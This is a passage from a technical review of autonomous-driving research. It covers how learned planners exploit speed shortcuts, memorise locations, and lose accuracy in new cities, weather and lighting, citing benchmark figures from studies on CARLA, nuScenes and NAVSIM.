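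Codevilla and colleagues then compared models trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, with four training runs for each amount. Ten hours gave the best average in most settings, especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar conditions. The table compares two models in more detail, giving the success rate for 10 hours of data first and for 100 hours second. Percentages are rounded down.

| Test conditions | Empty streets | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
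|---|---|---|---|
| Same town, same weather | 97 → 96 | 83 → 87 | 42 → 41 |
| Same town, new weather | 98 → 98 | 77 → 80 | 47 → 38 |
| New town, same weather | 66 → 72 | 49 → 49 | 23 → 21 |
| New town, new weather | 90 → 55 | 56 → 42 | 24 → 12 |

Most of the changes are small, and some favour the larger dataset. The big losses occur mainly where both the town and the weather are new. Traffic light behaviour follows the same pattern. When the training data increased from 10 hours to 100, the share of lights that the model crossed on red fell from 47% to 27% in training conditions but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather.

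Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on data that lack diversity. They also noticed that the model reacted better to vehicles whose make and colour were common in the training data.

Two details complicate the result. First, the networks were pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Without this pretraining, 100 hours of data gave the highest success rates, though these were still lower than a pretrained network achieved with less data. Second, in the new town, the 10-hour model did much better in new weather (90%) than in familiar weather (66%), the opposite of what one would expect. Earlier CARLA tests had shown the same oddity, so no single figure in the table deserves much weight.

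### The inertia problem

In the new town, with empty streets and new weather, the 100-hour model ran out of time on 42% of runs, up from 4%, while its collisions fell from 5.3% of runs to 2.7%. Often the car had stopped and never set off again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

If the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light, the training recording contains about 300 moments at zero speed, and the expert presses the throttle only at the last one. Zero speed therefore predicts "no throttle" almost perfectly. A model that relies on this cue may stop correctly at a red light but then stay there after it turns green, because its own speed is zero.

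Codevilla and colleagues counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. They attributed this to diversity growing more slowly than the dataset. But if the 10-hour training set is a fair sample of the 100-hour one, waiting makes up the same share of both, so this may not be the whole explanation.

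Alternatively, with more data from one town, the network may learn to set off in response to details of that town, such as how its traffic lights look in familiar weather. When those details change, it has only the speed cue to rely on. This would fit the results in training conditions, where timeouts in empty streets barely rose, from 1.3% to 2.3%. It fits less well with the results in the new town in familiar weather, where timeouts fell from 12.7% to 7.7%. The study did not test this explanation.

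Removing speed from the model's inputs is not a good solution, because the model needs it to decide whether to accelerate or brake and cannot get it from a single image. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the layers that process the image to also predict the car's current speed, which encourages them to pick up visible signs of how fast a car should be going, such as free space, bends and traffic lights.

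In the new town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% in empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The inertia problem remained, however. The network still receives the speed, and using it as a shortcut still lowers the training loss.

The random seed, which determines the model's starting values and the order of the examples, also had a large effect. When Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times with different seeds, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%, or 38% with ImageNet pretraining. Of two models that differed only in their seed, one used more throttle and hit more vehicles, while the other completed more runs but often stopped when nothing was in the way. With so much variation, four training runs for each amount of data are enough to show a tendency but not to measure it precisely.

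### Planning from the car's own motion

Speed is also the basis of the best-known shortcut in tests on real recordings. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. They built Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the vehicle's speed, acceleration and heading (its "ego status") and a navigation command. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two prominent end-to-end models that plan from camera images, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

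In the table below, the error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds. The last column gives the rate at which planned paths hit the edge of the road, a measure Li and colleagues introduced.

| Model | Error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no camera | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
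| VAD with ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

A network with no view of the road matched the camera models on the two standard measures, error and collisions. UniAD and VAD did as well only when they also received the ego status. Without ego status, both had a larger error than a rule of driving straight ahead. Only the road-edge measure showed a clear benefit from a view of the road.

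Ego-MLP's good scores leave open whether UniAD and VAD use their cameras, so Li and colleagues tested VAD by replacing all its images with blank ones. It could no longer detect any objects, yet its average error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the speed input while leaving the images intact raised the error to 3.19 m. Some sensitivity to speed is reasonable, since a slower car should plan a shorter path, but a planner that reacts this strongly to speed and this little to losing its images is not basing its plans on the road ahead.

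The shortcut also affects what a network learns from images. When Li and colleagues added ego status to their own simple camera planner, training converged very quickly, and the part of the network that represents the surroundings responded mostly to the area right around the car, often behind it, rather than to the road ahead as it did without ego status. The speed already accounted for most of the recorded driving, so the network had little error left to reduce by using the images.

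Repetitive test data can make useful vision look harmful. When Li and colleagues also trained their camera planner to recognize the map of the road, its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. But its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, because it got worse on straight roads and turns make up only 13% of the test scenes.

More varied tests expose the shortcut. *Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts that AD-MLP, an earlier model that uses no cameras and did well on nuScenes, fails on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop CARLA benchmark with 44 kinds of interactive scenario. The Bench2Drive paper attributes the failure to the benchmark's smaller share of straight driving compared with nuScenes.

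*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of a newer model, Impromptu-VLA. Like other vision-language-action models, it builds on a network already trained on large collections of images and text. Removing every image raised its open-loop error on nuScenes by only 7.1%, but lowered its safety score in a closed-loop simulator by 14.6%.

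Even in closed-loop testing, removing the images lowers the score only modestly, perhaps because the model was already driving badly. It collided in 76.6% of scenarios with images and 79.3% without. The score is also hard to interpret, because heavily blurring the images lowered it more than removing them did. Not every model of this kind has this weakness. *PixelPilot* (2026) reports that Impromptu-VLA and another model, OmniDrive, plan much better from ego status alone than from images alone, while the reverse is true of its own model.

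### Hiding the cue or changing the training

The simplest remedy is to withhold the misleading input. On nuPlan, *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that planners drove better in closed loop when they were given only the car's current position, without its speed or past motion. A compromise is to hide parts of the car's state at random during training, so that the network cannot always depend on them. Bansal and colleagues had done the same with past motion in ChauffeurNet.

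A model denied one misleading cue may learn to rely on another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a learned controller for fast-flying drones that copied its last speed command and, without access to that command, relied on the drone's measured speed. The paper also describes an approach by Wen and colleagues, who give extra weight to moments when the expert's action changes. In the braking example, these are the two frames a minute that the copying model gets wrong. Because these moments are rare, the approach has the usual difficulty of giving large weights to a few examples.

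Hiding speed from a planner removes useful information. In *DriveMLP* (2026), adding ego status, which includes speed, lowered the nuPlan score of a planner trained by behaviour cloning from 61.25 to 54.76, but raised the score of a different planner, trained by closed-loop reinforcement learning, from 78.79 to 90.38. This suggests that the problem comes from how behaviour cloning uses the cue. In closed-loop training, relying on speed alone leads to bad outcomes that training can correct. However, this only corrects shortcuts that cause trouble in the simulated scenes.

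### Separating the scene from the car's speed

In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, presented at AAAI in 2026, Tang, Feng and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the network's design. They argue that the root cause is architectural, because many end-to-end models mix ego status into their representation of the scene at an early stage, so the planner can use ego status without interpreting the road scene.

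Their model, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One represents the surroundings without ego status, detects objects and lanes, and plans. The other uses ego status and only plans. A final module combines the two plans according to the scene. On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD's average error was 0.47 m and its collision rate 0.12%, compared with 0.61 m and 0.28% for VAD. Tang and colleagues trained their own version of VAD, so its figures differ from those of Li and colleagues. On turns, the error fell from 0.91 m to 0.63 m, while the collision rate hardly changed, at 0.16% against 0.18%.

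On its own, the two-branch design reduced collisions from 0.22% to 0.15% but increased the error from 0.57 m to 0.62 m, because the scene branch could no longer correct for the car's movement and its picture of moving objects blurred. Tang and colleagues therefore trained the scene branch to imitate the sharper representation in the other branch, and added further components that reduced the error.

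When the speed input was falsely set to zero, AdaptiveAD's error rose to 4.08 m and VAD's to 5.54 m, both about nine times as large as before. At half the true speed, both errors were about five times as large as before. AdaptiveAD had a clear advantage only at an unrealistic input of 100 m/s, where its error was 5.06 m and VAD's was 14.93 m.

The closed-loop results on Bench2Drive are similar. Setting the speed input to zero lowered AdaptiveAD's driving score from 49.5 to 19.9 and VAD's from 44.4 to 14.6, a loss of about 30 points each. AdaptiveAD scored higher in both tests, but it still depends heavily on its speed input. Its final module can still favour the branch that uses ego status, which will usually be the right choice in repetitive training data.

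In *CausalVAD*, a later project from the same university group, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to correct for the influence of the driving context. Their network keeps a set of typical contexts and uses them to adjust its representation of the scene. They report greater robustness to biased data, but the contexts are learned from recordings, so they cannot represent a kind of situation that nobody recorded.

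### Seeing a hazard without braking for it

The shortcut persists in recent models that combine vision and language. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that these models follow a stated speed even when it is false and do not reliably check it against the images.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, examined Alpamayo-1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In 120 recordings of unusual events such as roadworks and dense crowds, removing the car's recent motion from the model's input had about 12 times as much effect as blanking the cameras on how far ahead the model planned to drive. Vision had much more influence on steering.

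They then placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane, 8 to 30 m ahead, in CARLA scenes from the Fail2Drive benchmark. Of the paths Alpamayo planned, 58.1% ran into the obstacle. Yet a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present from the model's internal representation of the images. In a closed-loop test of 24 scenes, a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. Alpamayo slowed down but still hit the car in 13 of them.

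Recorded driving seldom reveals or corrects this failure. Human drivers slow down early, so logs contain very few moments when a car is still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes. They therefore used only artificial hazards in their tests, and the results do not show how often the model would crash on real roads.

Their remedy leaves the trained network unchanged. While the model generates a path, an added penalty moves the planned stopping point to a safe distance before the obstacle. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and collisions in the closed-loop test fell from 13 to zero. The remaining failures in the CARLA scenes all involved obstacles 8 m ahead, where the car had too little room to stop.

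A car on the road has no such exact information, so Cercola and colleagues estimated the obstacle's position from the model's own representation of the images. At new CARLA sites, this reduced the share of bad paths from 65.0% to 11.7%, but the estimator stopped working on images from a different simulator. Refitting it to those images let it detect vehicles again, but it had trouble distinguishing a stopped car blocking the lane from a moving one, so it could not reliably indicate when to brake.

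## How much worse do models drive in places they have not seen?

A model that has memorized a street can plan a good path along it without working out the road layout from its cameras. This can raise its benchmark score if the test scenes come from streets that also appear in the training data. When Poh and colleagues removed this advantage from three camera-based planners, scores fell by 3.4 to 6.1 points out of 100. For two of the three, the share of scenes that scored zero roughly doubled.

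### Separating training streets from test streets

In NAVSIMv1, the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Deleting those scenes would have left too few, so Poh and colleagues split the data geographically, assigning whole districts of each city to training, validation or testing. This reduced the overlap to 0.2%. Each part includes all four cities, along with intersections, roundabouts and drop-off zones.

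The new split also changes the mix of cities. Its training set has about 50% more scenes from Singapore than the original, and Las Vegas supplies 55.6% of its test scenes instead of 33.5%. This change could hide the effect of new places if each model is tested only on its own split. On that comparison, the planner Latent TransFuser scores just 0.3 points lower on the new split, and a model without sensors scores 2.3 points higher.

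For a fairer comparison, Poh and colleagues trained each planner twice, once on each split, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither training set included these scenes, but the original split's training set often included another drive through the same place.

The results are PDM scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A scene scores zero if the car collides or leaves the drivable area, so a small error can lower the score a lot. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, the two versions' plans differed by only a few decimetres but scored 98 and 0.

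### What the planners lost

DiffusionDrive plans from cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser plans from cameras alone. Both also learn to map their surroundings. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) introduced DrivoR, which uses cameras and builds on a pretrained image network but does not produce a map. Ego-MLP, from Li and colleagues, is a small network that plans from the car's own motion, with no view of the road.

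The last two columns break down the loss by whether a training drive in the original split had passed the place. A negative loss means performance improved.

| Planner | Score, original split | Score, geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
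| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Most of the loss comes from scenes in which the planner fails completely. The share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive, from 12.1% to 15.1% for Latent TransFuser and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. In the remaining scenes, the average score fell by at most 1.4 points. So in unfamiliar places, these planners mostly drive as well as before but make serious mistakes more often.

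The most common serious mistake was leaving the road. Departures of more than half a metre account for almost half of DiffusionDrive's loss, while DrivoR's loss comes mainly from smaller ones. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lose about 1.4 points from collisions on the road.

Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain these results, at least for two of the planners. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser with three random seeds on each split, and the version trained on the original split scored higher in all 18 pairings. They trained DrivoR only once on each split, so its figure is less certain. On another 3,859 scenes in both splits' validation sets, DiffusionDrive lost 8.7 points and Latent TransFuser lost 4.8.

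The planners rank in the same order on both splits, but the gaps between them change. DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrinks from 6.4 points to 4.2, so about a third of the original lead came from places it had memorized. DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grows from 5.7 points to 8.3.

### Evidence that the models memorize places

The different mix of training data could account for part of the loss. Ego-MLP cannot recognize places but still lost 1.5 points, which gives a rough estimate of that part. If the new mix lowered the other planners' scores by the same amount, unfamiliar places would account for the remaining 4.6 points for DiffusionDrive, 2.3 for Latent TransFuser and 1.9 for DrivoR.

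The last two columns of the table are stronger evidence. Poh and colleagues counted a place as visited if a training drive in the original split had passed within 5 m of it in about the same direction. Of the 7,941 scenes, 6,769 met this definition. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at visited places and 0.7 elsewhere. The loss was largest where a training drive had passed within 2 m, and beyond 5 m it was indistinguishable from zero. If the original training data had simply been better, the planners trained on it should also have done better at places they had never visited.

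Singapore accounts for 739 of the 1,172 unvisited places, so they are not a representative sample. But the pattern also appears within single cities. DiffusionDrive's loss was larger at visited places than at unvisited ones, by 6.1 points in Singapore, 5.3 in Boston and 13.4 in Pittsburgh. Las Vegas had only 41 unvisited scenes, too few for a useful comparison. DrivoR showed no clear difference in Boston. Latent TransFuser's gain of 2.8 points at unvisited places disappears when about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore are excluded.

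Poh and colleagues also tested DiffusionDrive on scenes that its original version had trained on. The original version's advantage over the other version was about 7 points on these scenes, almost the same as in places where it had trained only on a different drive. For this planner, training on the same street helped almost as much as training on the test scene itself.

The maps that the planners draw show more directly what they have memorized. About 65% of the mapped area is hidden from every camera, either out of view or behind something. Poh and colleagues scored the maps by dividing the area where the drawn and real roads overlap by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The original version of DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible road and 0.65 on hidden road. For lane centre lines, it scored 0.32 on the visible part and 0.35 on the hidden part.

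DiffusionDrive uses only the current moment's sensor data, so it had no earlier view of the hidden road to use. The version trained on the geographic split still scored 0.48 on hidden road, some of which can be guessed from the visible part. It scored only 0.10 on hidden lane centre lines, which are much harder to guess.

Learning to imitate paths is evidently enough to make a planner memorize places, even without training it to draw maps. When Poh and colleagues removed the map training, the gap between DiffusionDrive's two versions stayed at about 5.5 points, and Latent TransFuser's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. At one wide intersection in Boston with no lane markings, the original versions of both planners followed the route that the training drives had taken. The version of Latent TransFuser without knowledge of that route planned a right turn that left the drivable area.

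Knowledge of specific streets can help a shuttle that drives the same few every day, and many driving systems carry a detailed map for the same reason. Unlike a map, which can be updated separately, knowledge in a network's parameters can change only through more training. In some scenes, the original versions reproduced the official map of a place even where the cameras showed something different. A planner that does this might follow the old layout after roadworks, although Poh and colleagues did not test that.

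### The same problem in online mapping

Researchers had already found this kind of leakage in online mapping, in which a network draws lane dividers, crossings and road edges from camera images as the car drives. Poh and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues (2024) found an overlap of about 85% between training and test locations in nuScenes and 54% in Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. The mapping networks lost about half their accuracy on splits without overlap.

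Lilja and colleagues examined the leakage in more detail the same year. On a geographic split of nuScenes, the average precision of one widely used network, MapTRv2, fell from 61.5% to 26.7%, and that of another, StreamMapNet, fell from 62.6% to 26.1%. More than half of each network's original score thus depended on being tested in familiar places.

These networks only draw maps, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse driving. Poh and colleagues used Lilja and colleagues' split to test SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that draws a map and plans a path. Its mapping precision fell from 55.1% to 22.3%, its average path error rose from 0.61 m to 0.76 m, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Each version of SparseDrive was tested on scenes from its own split, so harder scenes may explain some of the change. The test was also open-loop, like the nuScenes tests in which a model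 without cameras can do well.

### A conflicting result from Pittsburgh

*Driving on Memory*, by Christian Löwens and two co-authors, reaches a different conclusion about DrivoR. Its first experiment seems to support memorization. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored representations of images from up to ten earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot. These representations contain the road layout, and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but nothing about current traffic.

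This version scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 for DrivoR with neither cameras nor memories. Knowing the place and the car's current motion was almost enough for a top score. Each test lasts only four seconds, and the car's speed and acceleration at the start often reveal whether the human driver was already braking. The model without cameras also tended to drive more slowly where traffic was usually dense.

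The advantage shrank in Bench2Drive, a harder, closed-loop benchmark, where DrivoR had a driving score of 61.0 with cameras, 34.7 with memories and 11.6 with neither. Every scenario begins with the car stationary, so its initial motion provides no clues, and the routes last much longer.

This experiment shows that knowledge of a place can produce a high score, but it leaves open whether an ordinary DrivoR, which has cameras, relies on places stored in its parameters. To find out, Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh scenes from the training data and tested the model in Pittsburgh. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. They also removed two CARLA towns from the Bench2Drive training data, and the driving score in those towns barely changed (61.0 to 61.2). They concluded that memorized locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

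Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with other planners and found large losses. On recorded Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIMv1, DiffusionDrive's score fell from 85.8 to 75.0 and Latent TransFuser's from 79.4 to 68.8. Both lost less than one point in the other three cities, so the smaller training set was not the main cause. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, which suggests that part of the loss comes from unfamiliar local driving habits or manoeuvres rather than from failing to recognize places.

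One difference between the studies is the model. DrivoR's pretrained image network may help it handle unfamiliar roads. Among the three planners that use sensors, it lost the least on the geographic split, but it still lost 9.1 points in Pittsburgh at places where an original training drive had passed.

The tests differ too. Löwens and colleagues used NAVSIMv2, which scores a plan first on recorded scenes and then on computer-generated views from positions away from the recorded path. A memorized path may be less useful in the second stage, but flaws in the generated images may also lower every model's score, whatever its training data. Other road users react to the car in NAVSIMv2, whereas those in Poh and colleagues' tests follow their recorded paths.

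When Poh and colleagues ran only the first stage, with traffic that did not react, removing Pittsburgh from training lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 19.4 points and Latent TransFuser's by 15.9. Löwens and colleagues' two-stage score also includes recorded scenes, so a drop that large for DrivoR should have been visible unless the second stage offset it. So the generated views are probably not the whole explanation.

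Chance may also contribute. The first stage has only 174 Pittsburgh scenes, from 19 drives, and the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's loss runs from 12.0 to 28.9 points. With so few drives, DrivoR's small gain could easily be noise, but noise would be less likely to obscure a loss as large as DiffusionDrive's. Testing the DrivoR model trained without Pittsburgh on the recorded scenes would help settle the question, but Poh and colleagues did not do this. They also did not test Latent TransFuser on the generated views.

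A simpler explanation for the CARLA result may be that the model still had many towns to train on. Bench2Drive's training data cover 12 towns, so ten remained after Löwens and colleagues removed two. In the 2019 study by Codevilla and colleagues, a model trained in only one town did much worse in a new town, even in familiar weather. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the idea that a model trained in many towns depends less on any one of them.

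### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), Yan Wang and colleagues found that detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each car lost much of their accuracy on datasets from another country. The main cause was the different size of the cars there, not memorized streets.

A lidar usually hits only one or two sides of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. Suppose those cars are typically 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and the detector meets one that measures 4.7 × 1.9 × 1.7 m. If it draws a box of the typical size at exactly the right spot, the box fills only 62% of the car's true volume. Tests of car detection often require an overlap of 70%, so the detection would fail even though the detector found the car.

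Wang and colleagues corrected for this by resizing the cars in the training data to match the average in the target country and then training the detector further. This recovered much of the lost accuracy without any labelled scenes from the new country. Few differences between countries are so easy to correct. Road layouts, for example, vary from junction to junction, so they can't be summarised in three numbers as average car size can.

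A detection benchmark can also exaggerate the practical harm. A bounding box that is 80 cm too short may not matter to a car driving 30 m behind the detected vehicle, but it can matter a great deal to a car changing lanes in front of it.

### From Boston to Singapore

Moving from Boston to Singapore is a demanding test for planners because the cities differ in road layout and appearance, and people drive on opposite sides of the road. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore. They then let the model adapt as it processed each recording. The table gives results before and after adaptation.

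| Test location | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Holland Village | 1.32 → 1.25 | 0.51 → 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 → 0.98 | 0.10 → 0.06 |

Before adaptation, the error in Singapore was 74% to 116% higher than in Boston. The Boston error is probably lower partly because the usual training and test scenes of nuScenes share many streets. The geographic split of nuScenes, which tests on new streets but keeps both cities in the training data, raised SparseDrive's error by 25%. This suggests that driving in a new city is considerably harder than driving on new streets in a familiar one. But the collision rate was higher on the geographic split (0.79%) than in any of the Singapore districts.

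Traffic keeps left in all three districts, yet the collision rate before adaptation was five times as high in Holland Village as in Queenstown. The collision rate must therefore depend on layout, traffic or light as well as on the side of the road.

Adaptation during use, or test-time adaptation, updates a small part of a trained model as new data arrive. It needs no labels and no data from the new city in advance. In SparseDrive, Fang and colleagues adjusted 7,680 of about 86 million parameters, all of them values that rescale and shift signals inside the network. At each moment $t$, the method tries to reduce the loss

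$$L_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_{t,i}) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{p}_t(\theta) - p_t \rVert^2$$

Here $q_{t,i}$ is the probability the model assigns to its $i$-th perception output, such as "this object is a car", and $H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$ measures the model's uncertainty about that output. With natural logarithms, $H$ is 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.20 when $q$ is 0.95, so the first term rewards confident answers. In the second term, $\hat{p}_t$ is the current position the model predicts from the previous observation, and $p_t$ is the car's actual position. The factor $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

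A model's confidence can rise even when its answer is wrong, so Fang and colleagues keep an update only if it reduces the error in the second term. They also limit how far the parameters can move from their recent average. In the three districts, adaptation removed 10% to 36% of the increase in path error and 8% to 45% of the increase in collisions. The error in all three districts remained well above the error in Boston.

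A human driver controlled the car in these recordings, so the actual position $p_t$ showed the model what a competent person had done. If the model were driving, $p_t$ would result from its own earlier plans, and a wrong plan that the car carried out accurately would look correct. Fang and colleagues also report improvements in closed-loop simulation, but for noisy camera images rather than a new city.

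Developers can also collect data in the new city before the model drives there. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) built a library of typical driving situations, each linked to a recorded human path. For a new scene, a statistical method called a Gaussian process combines the paths of similar situations and estimates how uncertain the result is. High uncertainty indicates a scene unlike those in the library, so developers can choose such scenes for further training. Yasarla and colleagues report that RoCA adapts models to new domains better than ordinary additional training does.

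### Road layout, driving side, appearance and sensors

A planner that fails in a new city may have misperceived an unfamiliar-looking street, or it may have perceived everything correctly and chosen a bad path. To separate these possibilities, researchers can keep some conditions the same across cities. The Boston-to-Singapore test on nuScenes already does this by using the same sensor layout in both.

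In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that receives the positions of lanes, road edges and nearby vehicles directly from a simulator, so it cannot misread an image. After learning from human driving in Boston, it reached its goal in only 42% of closed-loop scenarios in Singapore. A different road layout and left-hand traffic can evidently cause serious trouble even with perfect perception. Some of these failures may be unrelated to the change of city, though, since planners trained by behaviour cloning can also fail in the city where they were trained.

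Wang and colleagues then adapted the planner without any demonstrations from Singapore. They built a simulator from the city's lane maps, speed limits and traffic density, and generated 25,600 starting situations. Copies of the planner controlled all the cars and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. To keep the planner's driving human-like, they also penalized it for abandoning actions that were likely in Boston.

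The success rate rose to over 90%. A separate score for how closely the simulated traffic resembled human driving rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. Some of the gain may not come from learning about Singapore, because practice in a simulator also teaches a planner to recover from its own mistakes. Still, the result shows that a map can replace many local demonstrations when perception is not the problem. A planner that works from cameras would also have to recognize the new streets.

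The effect of switching sides of the road is harder to isolate, because cities that drive on the left usually differ in other ways too. One way to imitate the switch is to mirror images from a country that drives on the right and reverse the steering direction. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) reports that PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, misinterpreted scenes after training on mirrored American images alone. Results improved considerably when it then trained on real left-hand driving too.

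After the combined training, the share of PilotNet's attention on left-hand road features rose from 41% to 53%. This measures which parts of the image influence the steering, not how well the car drives. Mirroring is also flawed because it reverses the lettering on signs as well as the traffic.

Changing how a scene looks while keeping its road layout makes the effect of appearance easier to test. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this by training models on Singapore streets redrawn in the style of Boston. When the models were tested in Boston, this training had helped perception more than planning. Together with the 42% success rate of a planner that used no images, this result suggests that appearance mainly affects whether a model recognizes the road, while layout and driving side also affect what it should do there. The models and measures differ too much to calculate what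 percentage of the total loss each factor causes.

These differences also limit what developers can infer from tests in one city. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compared how driving models respond to edited camera images in right-hand and left-hand traffic. For five models, only 60% of the values measured in left-hand traffic fell within the margin of error established in Boston. But a measure of time to collision with pedestrians ranked the models similarly in both, with a correlation of 0.77. Tests in Boston may therefore help a developer choose between models for Singapore, which drives on the left, but they cannot show how often the chosen model will fail there.

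## Which unfamiliar conditions, obstacles and road users cause the most failures?

Moving a car from Boston to Singapore changes the roads, light and traffic at once, so such a test cannot show how much each change matters. Two simulator experiments from 2026 vary them separately. Learned models performed fairly well in moderate rain, but city streets and darkness caused many failures. The worst results came from obstacles that required behaviour absent from their training data, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Pedestrian detectors also miss children nearly twice as often as adults.

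### Changing one condition at a time

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, describe driving conditions by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). They trained each model under one combination, such as a rural scene with cars on a dry summer day, and tested it under combinations that differed from it in one, two or three factors.

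The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that starts from recordings of real drives and redraws the camera image when the car leaves the recorded path. The model controlled the car in a closed loop for 200 steps at 30 steps per second, so each drive lasted less than seven seconds. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end without an event such as colliding or leaving the road. Each condition had 100 drives.

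The table shows how much a single change lowered success on average, compared with the conditions in which each model trained.

| Change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to moderate rain | 6.9% |

City streets are more cluttered, and vehicles and buildings hide more of the road. Darkness changes the brightness of the whole image and adds noise, whereas moderate rain leaves most of the road's shape visible. Animals may rank low partly because a seven-second drive mainly tests whether the car can follow the road.

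Some changes reduced performance far more. It fell by 84.6% when a model trained in autumn was tested in spring, and by 67.4% when one trained at night was tested by day, more than twice the drop in the reverse direction. The autumn figure may depend on a single recording, because the autumn-trained model in the study's comparison of dataset sizes learned from only one drive.

### Why the losses do not simply add up

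Mallak and Maalouf measured a loss of only 28.6% when a model trained in the country by day drove in a city at night. If the 31% losses from city streets and from darkness added up, the loss would be 62%. If each change independently spoiled 31% of the drives, 48% (0.69 × 0.69) would still succeed, a loss of 52%.

Overlap partly explains this, since a drive that would fail from either the city or the dark alone counts as only one failure. But overlap alone could not bring the combined loss below 31%. Darkness must also have made some city drives easier, unless the averages come from different mixes of models and drives. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting makes important edges visible again at night.

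Another possible explanation is that the city streets recorded on dry days were harder to drive. VISTA's images come from recordings, so a change of weather or time may also mean a different street. One model, trained on dry summer days in the country, had a success rate of 92.1% in the country at night, 60.6% in the city by day and 84.8% in the city at night. Its success rate in the city by day was higher in rain, at 80.7%, which street lamps cannot explain.

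Other combinations were much worse than either change alone would suggest. Models trained on spring days lost 81.0% on summer nights, and 82.6% when animals also replaced the cars. A rainy city with animals also changes three factors, but the loss there was only 22.3%, less than the average loss from a change to the city alone. The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a situation will be.

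### General image features and their delay

The type of network also made a large difference. Mallak and Maalouf compared a convolutional network, a standard design for image processing, with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Both scored 100% in their training conditions. After one change to those conditions, the convolutional network scored 40.9% and the transformer 63.3%.

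They then replaced the transformer's raw image input with features from a foundation model, a network already trained on a large general collection of images. They froze the foundation model, so training on driving data changed only the small driving network. The table gives success rates for three foundation models.

| Input to the driving network | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
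|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
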